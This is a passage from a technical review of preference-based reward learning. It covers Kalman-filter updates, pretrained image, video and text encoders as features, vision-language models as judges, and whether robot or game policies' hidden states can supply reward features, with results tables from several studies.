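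Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for asking about near-ties instead. Suppose the estimated gap between two responses lies between 1 and 5, and the gap between two others lies between −0.3 and 0.5. Zhao and Jun ask about the second pair, because the first gap is clearly positive and the preferred response is already known. Methods that reduce the widest uncertainty would ask about the first pair, whose estimate is much less precise. Zhao and Jun report that their methods consistently needed fewer labels on real and synthetic data.

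The right advice depends on the goal. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture fine differences between responses as well as identify the best one, so they want it to predict the winner of every pair correctly, including very close ones. That can take many labels, because halving the gap between two responses roughly quadruples the number needed to tell which is better. For training a policy, though, confusing two almost equally good segments does little harm, and large errors on unusual behaviour are much more dangerous.

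The choice of questions may also matter less than the embedding. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate uncertainty on top of language models, including ensembles of small heads and a Gaussian approximation for the weights of a linear head. The language model's size and starting weights had the largest effect. *RewardUQ* suggests that most earlier work, which started from a generic pretrained model, would have benefited from one already tuned for reward modelling.

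Careful selection of comparisons also helps less as labels accumulate. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) tested uncertainty-based selection on a small language model, retraining its last two layers after every 200 comparisons. This method beat standard training with both 1,400 and 3,500 labels. With 3,500, however, exploring uncertain comparisons had diminishing returns, and concentrating on responses that the model already rated highly worked better.

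### PreferenceEKF: updating after every label

Bayesian REX samples from scratch whenever the labels change. This is fine for one fixed ranking but slow for a program that learns from each answer before choosing the next question. Zhou and Biyik's method, PreferenceEKF, instead keeps a running estimate of the reward model's weights. It adapts the extended Kalman filter, an algorithm engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The weights take the place of the object's position, and each preference label is a measurement.

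The filter stores a mean $\mu$ for the weights and a covariance matrix that describes how uncertain they are. When a label $y$ arrives, it compares the label with the predicted probability $\hat y$ and adjusts the mean:

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\mu+K(y-\hat y)$$

The gain $K$ sets the size of the adjustment and is larger when the weights are uncertain and the comparison is close. It contains the same factor $p(1-p)$ as the Fisher information, so a label changes the weights little when $p$ is near 0 or 1. The filter then shrinks the covariance and can discard the label.

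The covariance matrix for a full network is too big. For the two-legged walker, a reward model with two layers of 64 units has about 5,400 weights, so its covariance matrix has 29 million entries. PreferenceEKF restricts the weights to a subspace with 200 directions, which reduces the matrix to 40,000 entries. It finds these directions by briefly training the network on eight labelled comparisons and recording how the weights move. Random directions also work if there are enough of them.

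#### Replacing pixels with one average embedding

Images need a further reduction. A segment of ten colour frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, contains 211,680 numbers. Zhou and Biyik report that the cost of the filter's update grows with the cube of the input dimension, which would rule out raw pixels. Their equations make this hard to confirm, since the only matrix that the update inverts is two by two. Either way, they avoid pixels in the filter by using a ResNet-18 that had already learned to classify photographs:

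1. They fine-tune the ResNet-18 and a new reward head together on 150 labelled comparisons.
2. They freeze the ResNet-18, which turns each frame into 512 numbers.
3. They average these embeddings over the ten frames, which discards the order of events, and give the filter only the 512 averages.
4. The filter updates the reward head within a subspace of 500 directions as further labels arrive.

If computation really grew with the cube of the number of inputs, reducing them from 211,680 to 512 would cut the computation for each update by a factor of about 70 million. The reward head has about 197,000 weights in two layers of 256 units, so the subspace matters here too.

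Zhou and Biyik tested this on three simulated tasks with five random seeds each, and a program supplied the labels. PreferenceEKF predicted new preferences about as well as an ensemble, and dropout did worse. Choosing the questions actively seemed to help overall, but the benefit varied by task. These results show that the filter can work with image embeddings, but not that it beats an ensemble. A good part of the labelling went into adapting the encoder before the filter started. Fine-tuning went through the 150 initial labels about 320 times, compared with only eight initial labels used with compact observations.

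#### Speed and accuracy with compact observations

The main experiments use twelve tasks with compact observations and no image encoder. Each run starts with eight labels and adds 60 more one at a time. With active selection, PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, while a version that samples only the last layer by Markov chain Monte Carlo took 780. An ensemble of five networks took about five times as long as PreferenceEKF.

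Last-layer sampling can take much less than the 780 minutes it took here. Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in five minutes. This version ran only about 32,000 sampler iterations in total, but it started a new chain after every label, and each iteration can require many gradient computations. PreferenceEKF and this version predicted preferences about equally well, so PreferenceEKF's clearest advantages are its speed and not having to store old labels.

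Active selection gave PreferenceEKF no statistically significant advantage over random questions. It helped the ensemble much more, but even then the ensemble predicted preferences less accurately than PreferenceEKF did with random questions. On labels from crowd workers, none of the five methods predicted preferences well, and none benefited from active selection. Zhou and Biyik think this is because the workers disagreed with one another, while their filter assumes a single set of preferences.

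Better predictions did not lead to better policies either. Zhou and Biyik used each reward model to label a fixed dataset for each task, then trained policies on the labeled data with five seeds per task. Across the twelve tasks, the policies scored similarly whichever method had produced the reward model, and they scored the same as or slightly below policies trained on the true reward. Tien and colleagues had already shown with their spinning arm that a reward model can predict preferences very well and still produce a bad policy.

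Training on a fixed dataset may hide differences between reward models, because the policy stays close to the recorded behaviour and so has less chance to exploit a reward model's mistakes. On expert recordings, it can do well by imitation, mostly regardless of the reward. These tests covered only compact observations, so it is unknown whether the reward models built on averaged image embeddings would train good policies.

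## Can encoders trained on other images, video and text be used?

An encoder trained on photographs, video or text from elsewhere needs no experience from the agent, and it may already recognise the objects that people look at when they judge a clip. PreferenceEKF's ResNet-18 is one example. Reward-learning methods use outside models like this for three different jobs:

- The model measures how similar the current observation is to a goal, and the similarity is the reward.
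- The model turns observations into embeddings, and a small reward head learns from labels how to score them.
- The model judges the agent's behaviour in place of a person, and a separate network learns the reward from those judgements.

Only the embedding with a reward head solves the problem of large inputs by itself, because the labels have to determine just the head's weights, and the head takes in a short vector instead of images. A similarity reward doesn't require training a reward model, but labels can't correct it if the encoder places a bad state close to the goal. Replacing the judge makes labels cheaper but leaves the reward network's input as large as before.

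### Similarity to a goal as the reward

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, built an encoder for this purpose, known as VIP. They trained a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, on Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. It saw no robots in training. To set a task, the user supplies a goal image $g$, and the reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces the distance to the goal:

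$$r_t=\|\phi(o_t)-\phi(g)\|-\|\phi(o_{t+1})-\phi(g)\|$$

If the distance falls from 5.0 to 4.6, the reward is 0.4.

Training makes this distance behave like a count of the remaining steps. It treats the last frame of each video clip as the goal. One part of the loss pulls the embedding of the first frame towards that of the last, and the other pushes each frame to be about one step farther from the goal than the next frame. Distances then tend to shrink steadily along a clip. In a small test, distances from ordinary contrastive training on video shrank less steadily, and an agent can get stuck where the distance stops shrinking.

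Ma and colleagues tested VIP on 12 simulated kitchen tasks, each filmed from three camera angles. A planner tried 32 candidate action sequences at a time in the simulator and favoured those with the most reward. With VIP, it solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it could try more candidates. With the other encoders, trying more candidates often lowered the success rate, because the planner found states that looked closer to the goal but were not.

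They also used VIP on a real robot arm with about 20 demonstrations per task. The policy learned by imitation, weighting all the recorded actions equally or weighting those with a high reward more. The table shows success rates in percent over ten attempts. R3M is another encoder trained on Ego4D, and the last column uses a VIP encoder trained only on the robot's demonstrations.

| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, unweighted | R3M, weighted | VIP from robot data only, weighted |
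|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| Pushing a bottle | 90 | 50 | 70 | 0 |
| Placing a melon | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Folding a towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, but the differences on the two harder tasks are large. The last column is good evidence for using outside data, since twenty demonstrations were too few to train an encoder and the robot's safety check stopped most of the runs that used it. But the same encoder also supplied the policy's input, so the failures may not all come from a bad reward.

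A goal image shows how a scene should end but not how the agent should get there. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that pushes an object to a target, where the user wants the object to stay out of a marked zone. A reward based on distance to the goal image was high even when the agent pushed the object straight through the zone. The encoder had trained on 500 demonstrations of the task, so a lack of relevant images was not the cause.

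A sentence can replace the goal image if the encoder learned from captioned images, as CLIP did. In *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), CLIP similarity solved only the easiest of seven simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart.

### A reward head on a frozen encoder

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *World-Env*, train a reward head to recognise when a robot has finished its task. Their robot policy has already learned from five demonstrations per task and then practises inside a world model instead of on a real robot. The reward model works as follows:

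1. It samples 32 frames from the video so far, each cropped to 384 by 384 pixels. In colour, that makes about 14 million numbers.
2. LLaVA, a frozen vision-language model, takes in the frames with the instruction and a question about whether the robot has completed the task.
3. The program takes a pooled embedding from inside LLaVA, ignoring the answer it would have written.
4. The reward head turns this embedding into a probability that the task is complete.

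Each frame of a recorded attempt has a yes-or-no label for whether the robot has finished by then. These labels come from the simulator's success criteria, not from preferences. During practice, an attempt ends once the predicted probability that the robot has finished passes 0.5, and the final probability is the reward for the whole attempt.

Xiao and colleagues also tried using LLaVA's written answer as the reward, without a trained head. The table compares success rates in percent on the four parts of LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks.

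| Reward during practice | Goal | Object | Spatial | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 84.0 | 74.2 | 84.2 | 57.0 | 74.9 |
| LLaVA's yes or no | 79.8 | 81.8 | 78.4 | 44.6 | 71.2 |
| Trained head on LLaVA's embedding | 86.4 | 86.6 | 87.6 | 57.8 | 79.6 |

Using LLaVA's own answers as the reward made the policy worse on three of the four parts, while using the trained head improved it on all four, though only slightly on the long tasks. The embedding probably contains information about success that LLaVA doesn't use well when it answers directly. Some of the gain may also come from the graded reward. The learning algorithm compares several attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when they all get the same yes-or-no answer.

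The head is small, but this design saves little computation. LLaVA's embedding depends on the whole video so far, so the full vision-language model has to run again after every step. ReWiND avoids this by embedding each frame separately.

Freezing the embeddings doesn't prevent the trained part from learning shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues noticed that if ReWiND's transformer received a position marker with every frame, it could predict progress from the frame's number alone. They therefore mark only the first frame, which still gives the transformer enough information about order to distinguish pushing from pulling.

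#### Text agents

The same approach works for language models that act as agents, for example by handling customer-service requests with software tools. A single attempt at a task can exceed 100,000 tokens. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) use a model called PRECOG-RM to predict whether such an attempt will succeed. Its encoder is text-embedding-3-large, a frozen text model that turns each action and each observation into 3,072 numbers. An attempt with 30 actions and 30 observations becomes 184,320 numbers, however long the texts are.

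A small two-layer transformer then reduces the whole sequence to a single embedding of 128 numbers. For each task, PRECOG-RM averages the embeddings of a few successful attempts into one reference point and those of a few failed attempts into another. The prediction for a new attempt depends on its distances to the two points:

$$\hat P(\text{success})=\frac{e^{-d_{\text{pass}}}}{e^{-d_{\text{pass}}}+e^{-d_{\text{fail}}}}$$

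An attempt at distance 1 from the success point and 2 from the failure point has a predicted success probability of 73%. The two reference points serve as the reward head, so a new task needs a few labelled attempts but no further training. The labels are the benchmarks' pass or fail results.

Gill and colleagues tested this on unseen tasks from three benchmarks, using attempts by three language models. They measured how often a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure; guessing would give 0.5. With about 33 labelled attempts per task, PRECOG-RM reached 0.93 to 0.95 on customer service, 0.87 to 0.92 on calling software functions and 0.78 to 0.87 on medical diagnosis.

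Much of this comes from the frozen encoder. Averaging the raw embeddings of an attempt and fitting a standard classifier for each task gave 0.89 to 0.93 on customer service. The trained transformer helps more when labels are scarce. With two successes and two failures per task, it did at least as well as the best per-task classifier with eight of each. But it did not transfer to other kinds of work, doing no better than an untrained transformer on a benchmark left out of its training.

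Gill and colleagues also used PRECOG-RM to provide rewards during reinforcement learning. They stopped each attempt early once the model predicted the outcome with high confidence, and used the predicted outcome as the reward. In one setting, this reduced the computation for training by 47%. The final success rate was 31.9%, compared with 35.0% for ordinary training and 20.8% before training. A more conservative setting reduced computation by 10% and reached 35.6%. These are averages over three runs that varied by several points, so the reduction in computation is clearer than the effect on performance.

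#### How much detail the features keep

Success and failure are coarse labels, and a robot's reward often depends on small differences in position. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) trains a compact model on features from pretrained image and language encoders to predict rewards computed by a formula. It concludes that modern vision encoders contain enough information to recover precise rewards, including on real robots. But a numerical target carries much more information than a preference label, so the result doesn't show that a few hundred comparisons are enough to learn a precise reward from these features.

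### Large models as judges

In RL-VLM-F, a method by Wang and colleagues, a vision-language model provides the preference labels. Given two images and a description of the goal, the model first compares the images in writing. In response to a second prompt, it uses this comparison to choose between them. The method discards pairs for which the model outputs no preference. Gemini-Pro labels the pairs for six of the seven tasks, and GPT-4V labels them for cloth folding, where Gemini-Pro performed poorly.

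The reward network in RL-VLM-F still takes in the full image. It is a four-layer convolutional network for the robot-arm and pole-balancing tasks, and a ResNet-18 for the tasks with cloth, rope and water. As usual, the method trains three copies. Each robot-arm task has a labelling budget of 20,000 comparisons, nearly four times the number of human labels used for each Atari agent in 2017. An automatic judge makes it practical to collect that many labels, but it doesn't reduce the work of training an image network on them.

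On six of the seven tasks, the resulting policies did at least as well as policies trained on labels from the true reward. Asking the vision-language model for a score from 0 to 1 instead of a comparison worked less well on every task. In the robot-arm tasks, Wang and colleagues also made the arm invisible in the images given to the model, so that its judgments would depend on the object. Hiding the arm is easy only in a simulator.

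Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, use embeddings to produce cheap labels and save the better judge for difficult cases. Their method, ROVED, uses LIV, an encoder that places images and task descriptions in the same space. It adds up the similarity between the description and each of a segment's 50 frames, and labels the segment with the larger total as preferred. It then compares this label with the current reward model's prediction:

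- If the two roughly agree, ROVED keeps the label.
- If the reward model gives the label a probability below one in a thousand, ROVED reverses it.
- In between, ROVED sends a limited number of pairs to the better judge, which can be a person or a large vision-language model.

The judge's answers train both the reward model and two small networks on top of the frozen LIV encoder. These added networks also train on inverse dynamics, predicting the action between two images. Without the added networks, or without the action prediction, the success rate rose at first and later fell. The judge's answers come from early, unskilled behaviour, and predicting actions seems to keep the encoder useful as the policy changes.

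On most of eight simulated robot-arm tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with half as many answers from the judge, and on opening a drawer it needed 80% fewer. Starting with an encoder already adapted to a related task reduced the number of answers further, from 25,000 to 2,500 in the best case. With Gemini as the judge, ROVED needed half as many queries as RL-VLM-F to get similar results. A Gemini label takes about five seconds, and an embedding label takes less than a hundredth of a second.

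The reward network in ROVED is a small dense network that takes the simulator's state and the robot's action as input, not images or embeddings. For these tasks, the state has 39 numbers, including the positions of the gripper and the objects, and the action has four. ROVED shows that embeddings can reduce the number of labels needed, but its reward network never had a large input. A real robot usually doesn't have exact object positions, so its reward network would need images, or the embeddings that ROVED uses only for labelling.

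### Do generic features reflect what people care about?

An encoder trained on photographs has no reason to give extra weight to the details that matter to a particular user. *What Matters to You?* (2023) proposed spending all the human feedback on correcting this, with a method called RAPL. Tian and colleagues later extended it to real robots. RAPL has four steps:

1. A person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst.
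2. The program measures the distance between two videos by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match the frames of one with the frames of the other. The cost of matching two frames depends on how different their embeddings are.
3. Training adjusts the encoder so that the second-best video is closer to the best one than the worst video is. The loss uses the Bradley-Terry formula with distances in place of summed rewards.
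4. The reward for a new frame is its match with the frames of a video that shows good behaviour.

In the main simulated test, a robot arm must push two objects to a target, and the user wants it to push them together, not one at a time. A harder version adds cubes that the robot should leave alone. A program ranked 150 sets of three videos. The table shows the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true one over 100 videos. In the last column, the encoder learned from videos of one robot arm and the reward model was tested on a different arm.

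| Reward | Pushing together | With clutter | Different arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Standard preference model | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet features | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M features | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| MVP features | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MVP tuned on task images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and MVP is an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images. All the rows except the standard preference model use the same optimal-transport reward, so they differ only in the encoder. The rewards from generic features are almost unrelated to the true reward.

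However, the generic features did contain the relevant information. RAPL started from the ImageNet encoder and trained only a new final linear layer, with about 16,000 weights, that reduces the encoder's 512 numbers to 32. A linear layer can't add information that the 512 numbers lack. Plain distance between the original embeddings worked poorly because it gave too much weight to irrelevant parts of the image. This also explains how *Rewarding DINO* can get precise rewards from features of this kind even though raw similarity performs so badly.

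The standard preference model trained the same layer on the same rankings and did worse than RAPL. Heat maps of the image areas that most affected its embedding highlighted the robot arm and the background, while RAPL's highlighted the objects and the target. Doubling the rankings to 300 shifted the standard model's heat maps somewhat towards the objects. Policies trained with RAPL succeeded about 70% of the time, and 45% with only 25 rankings. Policies trained with the other learned rewards succeeded around 10% of the time or less.

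Part of this advantage may come from extra data. RAPL computes its reward by comparing the robot's behaviour with ten expert demonstrations, which the standard preference model doesn't use. So the experiment doesn't show that training the encoder is always a better use of labels than training a reward head.

The real-robot experiments used human rankings, and collecting 200 for one task took about a day. Tian and colleagues collected 20 per task, trained RAPL on them and used it to rank 200 more pairs. They then trained the robot's policy directly on those rankings. In three tasks, the user wanted the robot to lift a cup by its handle, hold a bag of crisps by the edge, and pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl.

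Averaged over the tasks, the share of acceptable attempts rose from 27% to 67%. Training on 100 human rankings also gave 67%. A standard preference model trained on the same 20 human rankings left the average at 27%, and one trained on 60 raised it to 50%. Rankings based on R3M features lowered it to 17%. Each task had only 15 test attempts, but generic features clearly performed worse than features adjusted to the user.

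### Video reward models trained on robots

Another way to adapt an encoder is to train it on a large amount of robot video. Several recent reward models do this by fine-tuning vision-language models to estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. RoboReward and Robometer score a whole video using frames sampled at intervals. VLAC and Robo-Dopamine estimate the progress between two frames at a time and add up the results.

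Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, compared these four models with GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that they left unchanged. Their method, VLMeg, uses GPT-5.5 to judge whether the robot has succeeded, at most once per attempt, and includes that judgement as part of the reward. On 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, with policies trained from scratch, VLMeg did better than all the robot-trained reward models. The gap was largest in tasks that need precision. In easier tasks, such as closing a door, several robot-trained models also reached fairly high success rates.

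This comparison is between whole systems, so it provides little evidence about their features. VLMeg also uses three to five expert videos per task to fine-tune a video generator, which predicts what success should look like from each starting position. A small encoder trained on the expert videos then picks the frame of the attempt that looks most like success, and the robot gets an extra reward for following the generated video. In a test on closing a tap, GPT-5.5 judged success correctly every time with a reference image and 42% of the time without one.

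Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Robo-Dopamine on the same few expert videos, which improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others, including closing a door. A handful of successful examples seems too few to adapt a large reward model, much as 20 demonstrations were too few to train VIP from scratch.

Tian and colleagues' MVP results are a cleaner test of features because the reward formula stays the same. In the cluttered scene, tuning MVP on images of the task raised the correlation with the true reward only from 0.08 to 0.11. RAPL reached 0.61 there with 150 preference rankings, although it started from a different encoder. An encoder can learn what the scene looks like from images of the right environment, but not that the user wants the robot to leave the cubes alone.

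## Can a robot's or game agent's policy supply the features?

A policy chooses each action by turning the observation into hidden states, the activations inside its network. A reward head could reuse these with almost no extra computation. The policy has also learned from the task that people are judging, unlike an encoder trained on photographs.

### What a policy keeps

A policy that picks up a cup has to locate the cup, so its hidden states probably contain the cup's position. If the policy has a memory, they can also contain information about recent events. But a policy only needs features that help it choose actions. If two observations call for the same action, it can give them the same hidden state, and a reward head would have to give them the same reward. A robot carrying a glass of water across a kitchen can keep walking whether or not it has just spilled some, but a person would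 judge the two cases very differently.

Most of the evidence on what policies discard comes from vision-language-action models. These are robot policies that developers make by training a vision-language model on recorded demonstrations to output motor commands. According to *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), this training destroys much of the model's original ability with images and language. Some developers avoid the loss by freezing the vision-language model and training only a small action module. The policy's features are then those of an outside encoder, which limits how well they can adapt to controlling a robot.

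*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenVLA, a widely used robot policy, with the vision-language model it came from. OpenVLA had to put a carrot on the board that matched an instruction, for example one showing a yield sign, a blue shape or an arrow pointing left. The original model only had to report where that board was. OpenVLA did much worse in nearly every category, especially traffic signs, arrows, weather icons and public signs. It matched the original model only on colour, probably because colour is useful for control and appears throughout robot data.

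Acting on an instruction is harder than answering a question, so OpenVLA's hidden states could contain information that it fails to use. Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, tested a vision-language model's hidden states directly, before and after it was trained as a robot policy. At each of the model's 36 layers, they fitted a small network to estimate the depth of every pixel from the hidden states. The table shows the percentage of pixels whose estimated depth was within a factor of 1.25 of a reference estimate.

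| Layers | Before action training | After action training |
|---|---|---|
| First 9 | 71 | 62 |
| Middle 19 | 70 | 61 |
| Last 8 | 74 | 58 |
| Final layer alone | 75 | 51 |

The policy loses depth even though a robot needs it to reach for things. The module that generates the policy's actions receives information from every layer, so it can probably get depth from earlier layers. The final layer was the worst of all 36 for depth in this experiment, although it is the obvious place to attach a reward head. The experiment covers one pair of models and one set of simulated tasks.

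### Three ways to reuse a policy

Call the layers that produce the hidden states the trunk. A reward model can make use of a policy's trunk in three ways:

- Copy the policy's weights into a second network, add a reward head, and train the whole copy on labels. This may save labels, but it doesn't save computation, because the reward model is as large as the policy and has to process every observation itself.
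- Share one trunk between the policy and the reward head, and let both keep training it. One pass through the trunk then produces both the action and the reward.
- Freeze the trunk and train only the reward head on its hidden states. One pass can still serve both purposes, and stored embeddings stay valid.

A shared trunk has a moving-target problem, because the reward head's inputs change whenever the policy learns. Suppose an observation has the embedding (1, 0) and the reward head has weights (2, 0.5), which gives a reward of 2. A policy update then changes the same observation's embedding to (0.6, 0.8), and its reward drops to 1.6 although nobody has given a new label. The policy trains on the new reward, which changes the trunk again.

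The reward also changes during the 2017 training loop, but only when the reward model is trained on labels. With a shared trunk, the reward changes even between labels, because training the policy changes the trunk. Refitting the head to the old labels corrects this drift, but it requires keeping the raw segments and passing them through the trunk again for each refit, which removes most of the benefit of storing embeddings.

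Training on preference labels also interferes with the policy, because it changes the trunk and therefore the policy's actions. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a similar problem with a newly added action module, whose gradients damaged what the vision-language model had already learned. Blocking those gradients from reaching the trunk greatly reduced the damage. Blocking a reward head's gradients in the same way would stop it from disturbing the policy, but the policy's own training would still change the reward head's inputs.

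The reward model's inputs stay fixed if training updates only the policy's layers above the trunk, or if the reward model takes its features from a saved copy of an earlier policy. Once the current policy has diverged from that copy, each observation needs a separate pass through the copy.

### Copying the weights: DeepMind's Interactive Agents

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) built a reward model by copying a policy. The agent operates in a simulated house, where a person gives it instructions and asks it questions in free-form language. A typical request is to put a tissue roll in the bathtub. Each episode lasts five minutes.

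The agent receives camera images and text. Convolutional layers process the image, and a table of learned vectors represents the words. An eight-layer transformer combines the two, and an LSTM adds memory. Separate heads then produce the agent's movements and words. The standard version has 71 million parameters and was first trained to imitate human players.

The reward model has the same architecture as the imitation-trained agent, plus a small head that outputs one number, the utility $U$ of everything that has happened so far. Its training started from the agent's weights.

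Two episodes with different rooms and requests are hard to compare, so raters watched one episode at a time and marked moments of progress or error. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. The training program uses these marks to compare pairs of points in the same episode. If there are only positive marks between two points, the later point is preferred, and if there are only negative marks, the earlier one is. The program skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them. The loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with utilities in place of summed rewards.

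The reward for a step is the change in utility, $r_t=U_{t+1}-U_t$, so it is positive when the agent picks up the right object and negative when the agent drops it.

Training combines three losses with equal weights:

1. The first is the comparison loss from the raters' marks.
2. The second is an imitation loss. The reward model keeps the agent's action heads and continues to predict what human players did.
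3. The third is a contrastive loss, for which the network has to tell whether an image and a piece of text come from the same episode.

The last two losses train the trunk on something besides the marks. The team also added artificial mistakes to a third of the episodes, either by replacing the instruction with one from another episode or by replacing the agent's words. A reward model that ignored the instruction would do badly on these episodes.

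The policy began as another copy of the same imitation-trained agent. It trained separately from the reward model, so its updates did not change the reward model's inputs. During reinforcement learning, the software recreated recorded episodes and replayed the human's instructions while the agent acted freely. The agent also kept learning by imitation.

#### Results and model size

In live tests with people, the resulting agent succeeded in 89% of interactions, which is 93% of the rate human players achieved in the same role. The agent trained only by imitation did significantly worse. On a scripted test of placing one object next to another, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate.

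The team repeated the experiment with 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters. Performance rose with size, and agents trained with reinforcement learning did better than imitation-only agents at every size. The 71-million-parameter agent with reinforcement learning also beat the 165-million-parameter agent without it. The benefit was larger for following instructions than for answering questions. The team scaled the imitation agent, the reward model and the final policy together, so these results don't show how much a larger reward model helps by itself.

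For the tower-building task, the team collected feedback in two rounds. They gathered 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, trained a new agent, then gathered another 66,000 with that one. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than human players. Both the reward model and the agent restarted from the imitation-trained weights.

#### No test of the copied weights

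None of the experiments isolates the effect of copying the weights. That would require a second reward model with the same architecture, labels and losses but random starting weights. In the only comparison between reward models, one version had its utility head replaced with a head that predicts the raters' marks directly. That version did worse, but both started from the copied weights. The team also reports, without giving numbers, that the imitation and contrastive losses helped the reward model.

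The study therefore shows that a copied policy can become a good reward model, but not that copying was necessary. Copying is also unlikely to have helped much here, because good starting weights usually matter most when labels are scarce, and the raters made more than 900 times as many marks as there were human labels for each Atari agent in 2017.

### A reward head on a game agent's hidden states

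*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) did compare a policy's features with an alternative, using far fewer labels. The agent plays Bleeding Edge, a team combat game for the Xbox. It is a transformer with 103 million parameters that learned to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, then 300 selected examples of its task, which is to run from a random starting point to one of three pads that launch players onto the main island. The goal was to make the agent always choose the same pad.

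The compression happens in several steps:

1. Each frame has 128 by 128 pixels in colour, or 49,152 numbers. A convolutional network turns it into 1,024 numbers.
2. The transformer combines the last 32 frames, about three seconds of play, into a hidden state of 1,024 numbers for each step.
3. A small network reduces each hidden state to three numbers.
4. A second small network turns the 300 numbers from 100 steps into one score for the whole attempt.

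A 100-step attempt therefore shrinks from 4.9 million numbers to 102,400 before it reaches the two small networks. The labels train only these networks, which have about 340,000 weights. A program generated the labels by ranking attempts that reached the chosen pad above those that didn't, and faster successful attempts above slower ones.

After training on about 100 comparisons, the reward model correctly predicted more than 90% of preferences between new attempts. Those comparisons all came from one ranking of about 15 attempts, which contains only about 40 bits of information, so the hidden states must have made the relevant difference easy to find.

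For comparison, Jelley and colleagues replaced the hidden states with a random linear projection of each image to 512 numbers. The reward model then did worse at every number of comparisons. With the right-hand pad as the goal, its accuracy fell to about 20% as labels increased, much worse than guessing. It probably relied on a spurious feature. In the training data, 84% of the successful runs to that pad came from a single starting point, and the reward model seems to have learned to prefer short runs from there. With the policy's hidden states, it learned the actual preference from the same data.

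However, a random projection is a weak baseline. It has half as many numbers per step as the policy's features, has no access to earlier frames, and cannot recognise an object that moves around the image. The test shows that the policy's features are useful, but an image encoder such as DINOv2 might have done equally well.

Jelley and colleagues then used the reward model to train the policy, updating only the layers after the transformer to avoid the moving-target problem. In 9,600 episodes, about a day of play, the agent learned to reach the left-hand pad consistently, even when the reward model was trained on 100 comparisons. It reached the right-hand pad only about 40% of the time, because it almost never went there from the starting points on the right and so rarely earned the reward. They fixed this by first training the agent to imitate the 20% of recorded attempts with the highest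 predicted reward.

### Predicting success from a frozen robot policy

Robot policies that learn by imitation never have to estimate how well an attempt is going. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested whether the policies' hidden states contain this information anyway. They collected 311,719 frames from 1,400 successful and failed attempts at the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, part of the LIBERO benchmark.

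A linear probe, a linear model fitted to frozen activations, predicts a target value for each frame from that frame's features alone. In a successful attempt of $T$ steps, the target at step $t$ is $0.99^{T-1-t}$, so it is 1 at the last step and about 0.61 fifty steps earlier. In a failed attempt, the target is 0 at every step.

The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the probe explains. A perfect probe scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. OpenVLA, π0.5, SmolVLA and π0 are robot policies, while DINOv2 and CLIP are outside encoders.

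| Features | New attempts at known tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| SmolVLA | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Measurements of the robot's own body | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Share of the attempt completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Which task it is | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A probe could still predict the target from just the task and the time elapsed. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task and the same step, where one frame had a clearly higher target. The π0.5 probes gave that frame the higher score in about 92% of pairs.

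#### What do the policy's features add?

On new tasks, π0.5's features explain only 4 percentage points more of the variation than DINOv2's, which explain 12 points more than a random projection. The 4-point lead is uncertain because the table reports the best of several layers for each policy but not for DINOv2 or CLIP. Zhang and colleagues ran the matched-pair test only on π0.5's features, so that test does not show a difference from the other features either.

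The best features also came from early in the policies. π0.5's came from its vision encoder, before the image features are combined with the instruction. On new tasks, OpenVLA's best features also came from its vision encoder, which combines DINOv2 and a relative of CLIP and was trained further on robot data. Much of the value of these policies' features may therefore come from an outside encoder.

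Later layers do take in the instruction, which could help because the same scene can be a success for one request and a failure for another. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing the instruction while keeping the image. The scores changed, but not in a way that would reward the robot for following the instruction. One π0.5 probe gave a higher score with the correct instruction in only 54% of cases, and two others did so in less than half.

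π0's poor result could mean that heavy training on actions destroyed the information, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. But π0 did worse than a random projection, and other researchers have predicted failures from its hidden states fairly well, so the problem may be specific to this model version or the layers tested.

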